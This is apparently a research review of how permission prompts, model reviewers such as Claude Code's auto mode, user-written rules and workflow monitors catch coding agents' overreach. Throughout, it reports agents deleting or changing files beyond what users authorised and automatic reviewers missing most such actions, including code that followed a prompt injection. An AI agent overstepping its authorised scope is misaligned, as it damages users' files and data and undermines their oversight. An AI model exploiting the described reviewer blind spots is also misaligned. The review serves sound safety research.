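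Claude Code made 253 changes in response to these requests. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because the reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the changes. Among the 160 changes it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between their 81% and Anthropic's 17%, which they attribute to differences in the tasks tested. That is reasonable, since they wrote every request to be ambiguous, but auto mode is supposed to handle ambiguous requests. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode blocks include an agent that is asked to "cancel my job" and guesses which job the user means. Anthropic's August account of its safety testing does not mention AmPermBench.

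In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and through Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked authorised actions about as often as out-of-scope ones. In Claude Code, for example, the reviewer blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions and 19 of 52 authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Codex figure doesn't describe its default behaviour, because the researchers made it review changes inside the sandbox, most of which would otherwise have run without review.

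Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
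|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests come from a second round of judgments, so Claude Code's figure differs from the 54% above. Across three rounds, Claude Code's reviewer missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions, so small differences between products mean little.

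Missing information therefore explains most of the misses, but the reviewers could still have blocked the actions and left the agent to ask the user what was allowed. Anthropic's policy calls for this when a request is vague and the action is destructive. A reviewer that followed such a policy consistently would have had a low miss rate here and a high false alarm rate. The one in Claude Code blocked some authorized and some unauthorized actions without telling them apart.

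Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. This differs from the common mistake in auto mode because the reviewer approved actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised.

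The clearer requests had an even larger effect on the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so their reviewers had nothing to catch and added no safety. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed statements of what the user had authorised from a set of harmless tasks, and overreach in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

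Few users write requests that precise. Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were always complete and correct. Agents also rarely ask for clarification when a request is vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks with no reviewer in place. In the runs where agents acted, they chose the wrong target or went too far 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Telling agents that a mistake would affect a shared or live system made them only slightly less likely to act.

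### Harm that the command does not show

A precise request doesn't help if the reviewer cannot tell what a command will do. For instance, a command to clear out old build files runs instructions stored in the project. Depending on the folder, those instructions may delete only temporary files or may delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but the command ran a harmful tool in one and a harmless tool in the other. With auto mode reviewing, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced its reviewer with their own, which runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reads a report of what changed before deciding. Harm fell to 6.9%, and false alarms on the harmless tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

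Making the reviewer stricter did not have the same effect. Without the report, the researchers' reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts.

The agent in these tests was the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, and the reviewer in auto mode was an OpenAI model, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships. Running a command in advance works only if the harness can contain and reverse its effects, so the researchers disconnected their test environment from the network.

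### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

In both products, the reviewer usually comes from the same company as the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer is hardly a second opinion, because the two models learned from similar data and will tend to make the same mistakes. Some evidence supports this. Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying design. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), model judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them.

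Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a form of bias that does not depend on the model family. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, and the models were more lenient when the action appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection. Models rated the same action more harshly in a fresh conversation, and telling them that they had written it made little difference. Auto mode and Auto-review both call the reviewer separately, so they should avoid most of this effect even when the reviewer and the agent are the same model.

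Would a reviewer from another company do better? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models' error rates are p1 and p2 and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared errors is:

**p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))**

In their data, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, by one method of measurement. If two models from the same family were each wrong 20% of the time, both would be wrong in 9.8% of cases. Replacing the second with an equally accurate model from another family would lower that to 8.2%, while replacing it with a model from the same family that is wrong only 10% of the time would lower it to 6.3%.

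Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. These results come from true-or-false statements rather than agent actions, but Yang's *Evaluate the Stack* also found that judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company.

Using a reviewer from a different model family may mostly change how strict the review is. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. None was good at telling correct code from wrong code. The four Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

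Using a stronger reviewer from the same company does not reliably fix the problem either. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted. But on AmPermBench's vague requests, Yang and colleagues found that a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions in Codex, while the usual one missed 77. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and the harness blocks any action that gets no verdict. False alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

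The agent and the reviewer both worked from a request that left out the rule, so a stronger model or one from another company could not have read the rule there either.

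## An experiment on human approval with 1,053 testers

People who leave a rule out of a request usually still know the rule, so they have an advantage over any model reviewer if they read the approval prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review these prompts, as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time.

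### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment prepared for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approval prompts.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved. Auto mode judged the same commands.

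The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers let through 910, nearly eight times as many as the 116 that auto mode let through.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

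Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue that builds up during the session cannot explain most of the misses. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

### The six commands that only people caught

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

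| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and the tester, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the tester raises detection by about half a percentage point, while adding auto mode to the tester's review raises it by 76 points.

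The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught 13.6% of commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of these if people and auto mode failed independently. A number as low as six would then arise by chance less than 1% of the time, if each trial counts as independent. The testers' miss rate was 86% overall but 95% on the commands that auto mode had already missed.

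This overlap matters less than the testers' low detection rate. Even if the person's failures had been fully independent of auto mode's, the person would have added only 1.5 percentage points. A careful reviewer who caught half of auto mode's misses would have added 5.5 points.

Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If hundreds of testers saw the same few commands, most of auto mode's misses could come from one or two that looked harmless to everyone. The 89% could then change a lot with a different set of commands.

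Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode flagged. If auto mode had left the final decision on these commands to the user instead of blocking them, only 137 would have been stopped, slightly fewer than the testers stopped with no reviewer at all. The true figure should be higher, since people would presumably read a prompt more closely if it carried a warning. But a reviewer that can only advise is much less useful if users don't read the prompts.

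### Which way the design pushes the result

The testers worked in a prepared environment, so approving a deletion put none of their own work at risk, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing there mattered. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This part of the design probably makes people look worse than they would be on their own code.

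The effect of knowing about the evaluation is harder to predict. People tend to take more care when they know someone is watching, which would raise the refusal rate. But these testers thought they were in a coding study, so they may have put that extra care into the code and paid less attention to the prompts.

Every planted command was clearly dangerous and unrelated to the agent's work, so it should have been easier to spot than ordinary overreach, which looks like a sensible next step. This probably helped auto mode more than it helped people, because auto mode compares each action with what the user asked for. Auto mode missed 11% of these commands, compared with 17% of the real overreach in Anthropic's earlier test and 70% of the dangerous changes it reviewed in AmPermBench, where the requests were vague. People know what they meant by a vague request, but the experiment gave them no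 chance to use that knowledge. On vague requests, the gap between people and auto mode could be much narrower, or even reversed.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers, or auto mode in the same sessions, refused harmless actions. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored the same as the average tester. The closest available comparison is with real users of Claude Code, who refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about that often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. After 50 prompts, though, they refused only 5% of dangerous prompts, barely more than the 3% of all prompts that real users refuse.

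Finally, Anthropic makes auto mode, which won the comparison, and published the result in the announcement that the result supports. It also wrote the reviewer's policy and had some influence over the experiment. If the planted commands resembled the examples in that policy, auto mode would look better than it is. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful commands through.

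These flaws mostly favour auto mode, but people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match it. Two independent experiments also suggest that people are poor at this kind of work. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, although 75% had said they were confident about spotting AI risks. They received no approval prompts telling them to look for problems, so the result shows how much people trust an agent rather than how well they read prompts.

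The other experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Reviewing was their whole job, and there were too few requests to tire anyone. With the kind of approval prompt that most agents show, they caught 45% of the unsafe requests, which is much better than 13.6%, but they still approved the other 55%. They also approved 92% of the harmless requests.

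### Why 97% approval does not prove inattention

Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. The company suggests that many users click through by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate is almost no evidence of it.

The share of prompts that a user refuses is:

**d × c + (1 − d) × f**

Here d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the user refuses 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they prefer another approach. A user who refuses every dangerous command will approve 96.9% of prompts, and one who refuses none of them will approve 97.0%. These rates are too close to tell the two users apart, so an experiment has to plant dangerous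 commands.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same population that approves nearly every command is quite willing to reject what Claude proposes. But rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to revise it, and a user can dislike a safe plan, so this doesn't mean that 39% of commands also deserved refusal.

It does fit what developers say they focus on. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Agents often misunderstand tasks and rarely issue destructive commands, so a developer with limited attention may be right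 to focus mostly on the plan, although one of those rare commands can do far more damage than a bad plan.

### How users loosen their own permissions

Many users see few prompts because they have turned them off. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. That can mean hundreds of prompts a day. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

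As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. If all three figures are shares of active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who had written such a rule had in effect allowed the agent to run anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

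Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% combines very different choices, since turning off prompts for a command that only runs tests is quite sensible.

Permissions loosened in this way tend to stay loose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products, 15 of which asked for approval during a task. It found that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no product had a systematic way to narrow it again. Auto mode is a partial exception because it suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode.

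How much safety auto mode adds depends on these habits. In the quarter of sessions that start without checks, the miss rate without auto mode is 100%, compared with 86% for the testers. Anthropic acknowledges that a user who reads every prompt carefully may be safer without auto mode, and its claim of greater safety is about the typical user.

Damage reports alone do not show how much harm the loosened permissions cause, because a common mode of use can produce many incidents without being more dangerous. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 80 of them (28%), users had approved all actions in advance. That is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. The match may be a coincidence, because the reports also cover other products and sessions vary in length and risk.

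### Careful people who still click through

General carelessness does not explain these results well. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secrets, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone can read every line of a proposed code change and still approve the commands that produced it without reading them. Reviewing the code would not reveal, for instance, a command that copied a password to a website.

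Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Less careful review may be the cause rather than the effect, since people who approve more freely probably run into more problems. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review prompts less closely, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

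Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things and "after that, I stopped caring", they said. Another said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver something.

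In the same survey, 77% still said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups differ, and the testers weren't protecting their own files. Even so, a test with planted commands is much stronger evidence of how carefully people check than what they say about themselves.

The prompts are also partly at fault, because some do not give users enough information, however carefully they read. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of such prompts, which typically showed a command but not its effect on files.

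### Asking less often about more important things

Several researchers conclude that agents should ask people fewer and better-chosen questions. Wang and colleagues propose that software filter out the clear cases and leave people the ones that need human judgment. People's attention is limited. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

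The most explicit argument for asking for approval less often is Turan's simulation of a reviewer who gets tired, whose detection rate never falls below 20%. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If they are typical, cutting the number of prompts would raise detection from about 5% to 17%, and reviewers would still approve most dangerous commands. Fewer prompts will help much more if each one is also easier to judge.

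Hossain and colleagues tested that part of the idea. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent instead builds a report from the raw invoices and asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the report breaks the user's instruction. The researchers compared four versions of the prompt, each with 20 participants.

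| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

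Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a full log to a statement of the combined effect, may also have helped, but there were too few participants to rule out no benefit. People refused slightly more harmless requests as the prompts improved, but unsafe approvals fell about five times as much.

Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, which few people would tolerate several times a day. Five would take less than three minutes. One reason to ask for approval less often is therefore to give people enough time for the better prompts.

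The system still has to select which actions need a person's approval, and if it misses a dangerous one, the person is never asked. Salerno and colleagues suggest selecting actions by their consequences, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for those that nobody can undo. Similarly, 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

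Having agents ask users about ambiguous instructions looks especially promising. Model reviewers did badly on vague requests because the user's limits weren't in anything they could read. The user can state those limits in a sentence if the agent asks a question such as "whose files may I delete?" But to approve a command, the user has to work out what it does, which a model can often do better. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when an agent asks them about intentions.

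Asking people about more important decisions doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently of the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work through a data set with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions with two defensible options, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and people might resist more if it proposed something harmful. But an agent that words its own requests for approval can evidently influence the answers. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by basing their prompts on a separate record of what the agent did, rather than on the agent's own account.

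Auto mode puts only half of the proposal into practice. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. But auto mode normally blocks a risky action and lets Claude look for another approach, so the user may never hear about the decisions that mattered most. Users can also reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance, which *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested with people who do not program.

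Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, even though the company's own testers added just half a percentage point to auto mode. The experiment measured only paid testers, who might be facing the fiftieth prompt of a session on someone else's code. An engineer who checks one database change, knowing what it could destroy, is in a very different position.

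## A comparison of three permission designs with people who do not program

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested whether people without a software background supervise an agent better if they write its rules in advance. They did worse. Participants who wrote rules stopped 40% of the agent's overreach, while those who approved or refused every action stopped 60%. The experiment appears in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

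*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offers little transparency or control. User-written rules are an appealing alternative because the user decides once and the harness applies that decision every time.

### One simulated day, supervised in three ways

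Yan analysed results from 113 people in the United States, who each used one of three permission designs. They supervised a scripted assistant that sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. The assistant used no real accounts or money.

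In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, 44 people had an automatic reviewer, a Claude model that let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

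| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review did (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let nearly all the required actions through, so the higher blocking rates did not come from refusing everything.

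The automatic reviewer in this experiment passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people did all the blocking in that group too. The 54% is therefore weak evidence about products such as auto mode, where the reviewer blocks actions itself.

Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. This doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved each action was 25.0 points, though only 16 of them wrote rules.

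The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. People took about 31 seconds to write the rules and would not have to write them again the next day, so the saving would probably grow with use.

All three designs were safer than no safeguard, which would have let all seven overreach actions run. But the miss rate was still 60% with rules and 40% with a prompt for every action.

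### How the decisions came back to the user

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Under the "ask" rules, they were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions. They individually approved 133 of these, and another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so 148 overreach actions ran in this group.

The share of overreach that such a system blocks is:

**share under "never" + share under "ask" × refusal rate**

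When a permission system asks the user to decide, its protection depends on the user's answers. Here the rules blocked 12.7% of overreach outright and referred 81.2% to the rule writers. They refused 33.2% of what was referred to them, so the system blocked 39.6% in total. The people who approved each action refused 60% of overreach. If the rule writers had refused at that rate when asked, their system would have blocked 61%, about as much as a prompt for every action.

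The prompts in the two groups did not cover quite the same cases, because "never" and "allow" rules had already settled 19% of the overreach in the rules group. This difference cannot explain the whole gap if the groups were otherwise alike. Even if people approving each action had refused every case of the kind that the rules settled, they would still have refused about half of the remaining cases, compared with 33% for the rule writers.

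The reason the rule writers approved more is unknown. They may have felt that their rules already protected them and treated the prompts as a formality. With only 35 people in the group, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

Rule writers had a sensible reason to choose "ask" so often, because a single rule had to cover actions they often judged differently. Before the task, every participant judged two examples in each category. For spending, one was a small fee needed for something the user had requested, and the other was an optional extra the user hadn't requested. In 66 of 140 cases, a rule writer gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules.

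Private information was different because both actions in that category were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and then approved 32 of 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. However, when they wrote the rule, they did not know that no useful action would need private information.

Approving overreach was not always a mistake, because Yan defined it by the assigned task, not by what the participant wanted, and some of the extra actions were helpful. In the group that had to approve or refuse each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group refused 68% of overreach, and the rule writers refused 39% of the overreach they were asked about.

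Other results suggest that answers to the prompts did not reflect firm preferences. Before the task, the rule writers had said that an assistant should never do certain things. When 56 such actions later came up as prompts, they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, or may have cared less because nothing real was at stake. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

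### Narrower rules and predicted permissions

With more specific rules, users might be able to make more decisions in advance. A user could allow messages to one colleague but still have to approve messages to anyone new. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose such a rule for the user to confirm.

Software could also predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an assistant could share and trained a system to predict their decisions. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions. It was right 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions.

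But a system that learns from approvals also learns from careless ones. Participants in Yan's rules group usually said yes when asked to approve an overreach, so a system that accurately predicted their answers would have allowed most of the overreach without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

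Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. In Yan's experiment, a researcher had checked the category of each action, so the rules always applied to the right ones. In a separate test, a model sorted 120 tools into categories using their descriptions. Simulated "never" rules then failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were hard to classify, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower. However, none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, and ones that were could cause more errors.

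### Why people did so much better than the paid testers

In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action refused 60% of overreach. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, although these should have been easier to recognise. The two experiments differ in many ways, and neither tested those differences one at a time, so no explanation of the gap has been tested.

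One possible explanation is how often danger occurred. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions were overreach. The paid testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless prompts. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

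Psychologists distinguish two possible causes of such misses. Let H be the share of dangerous items a person flags, and F the share of harmless items they flag. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person can tell dangerous items from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before they flag something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

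A rough calculation suggests that rarity alone probably does not explain the gap. The people approving each action refused 60% of overreach and about 6% of required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. If rarity had made them so reluctant to refuse that they refused only 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts of all kinds, they would still have caught about 47% of the overreach with the same d′. To catch as few as the paid testers did, they would have had to refuse only about one harmless prompt in 500. The calculation treats each group as a single reviewer and assumes that the two tasks were equally difficult.

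It is also uncertain how well results from visual search apply to approval prompts. In some experiments where people sort items without being told whether they are right, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start putting borderline cases in the rare category. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity made people more reluctant to choose the rare category when they received feedback after every item. Approval prompts give partial feedback, since a user sees a harmless command succeed but may never learn that another command leaked a password. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which could mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

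Detecting fraudulent emails is closer to reviewing an agent's requests. Sarno and Neider (2021) found in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* that rare attacks and a heavy email load can both affect how people classify messages. But detection was near chance in all their experiments, even when attacks were more common.

A high share of dangerous requests does not guarantee good decisions either. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts with Yan's automatic reviewer and 39% when people approved every action, but people refused it no more often with the reviewer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, yet people shown an ordinary approval prompt approved most of the unsafe ones. In research on rare targets, the targets typically make up only 2% to 5% of cases, so these two experiments cannot show what happens when danger is rare.

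Short sessions may also explain some of the gap, but only a small part, because the paid testers did badly even early in a session. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, and attention drifts during longer work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. They missed more targets when only 10% of displays contained one than when 50% did, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

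People in Yan's experiment were unreliable even when fresh, approving 40% of overreach within 18 decisions. Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to simulate a reviewer who starts out making no mistakes.

Plain language probably also helped. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is easier to judge than a shell command that does the same thing. But all of Yan's participants saw the same descriptions, so the experiment did not measure how much difference the wording made.

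Yan's participants also had more reason to pay attention to the prompts than the paid testers did, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Yan's participants knew that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. They had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant may do on its own, several of which described the kinds of overreach they were about to see. This difference in preparation could matter as much as how often danger occurred, and it makes 60% a generous estimate of how well people would do in ordinary use.

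If rarity is part of the problem, a company could plant harmless test prompts to keep users alert, but results from other settings are discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as difficult to reduce.

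### Showing the consequence of a whole workflow

Yan's prompts described one action at a time, which works when the action itself shows what is wrong. Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that states the combined effect of several steps, for cases like the auditor's report built from raw invoices.

A monitor works out the combined effect from its own record of the agent's actions. When the agent creates a file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain material from everything the agent used to make it:

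**sources of new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …**

This will sometimes list a source that contributed nothing, but it avoids silently losing track of sensitive data. Before an important action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The prompt links the combined effect to the recorded steps but does not show whether the action is a violation.

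The evidence that stating the combined effect helps is weak. Stating it reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 points after adjustment, compared with a log of the same facts, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

The monitor did better when it blocked actions itself. Hossain and colleagues tested it with two small language models, each facing 120 attacks. Without the monitor, the attacks led to unauthorised effects in 52 runs with one model and 58 with the other. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknown cases, these numbers fell to six and seven, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

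These results depend on the monitor having a complete record of what the agent does. With incomplete records, it detected 64% of multi-step violations, down from 86%, and the agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks because the monitor blocked so many unknown cases. The monitor detected 75% of attacks that were adapted to it before the test and not changed during it.

Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and asking people about the unknown cases. In Yan's study, the automatic reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but the participants then approved 46% of them. If the reviewer had instead blocked everything it passed to the participants, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required, including the ride to the airport.

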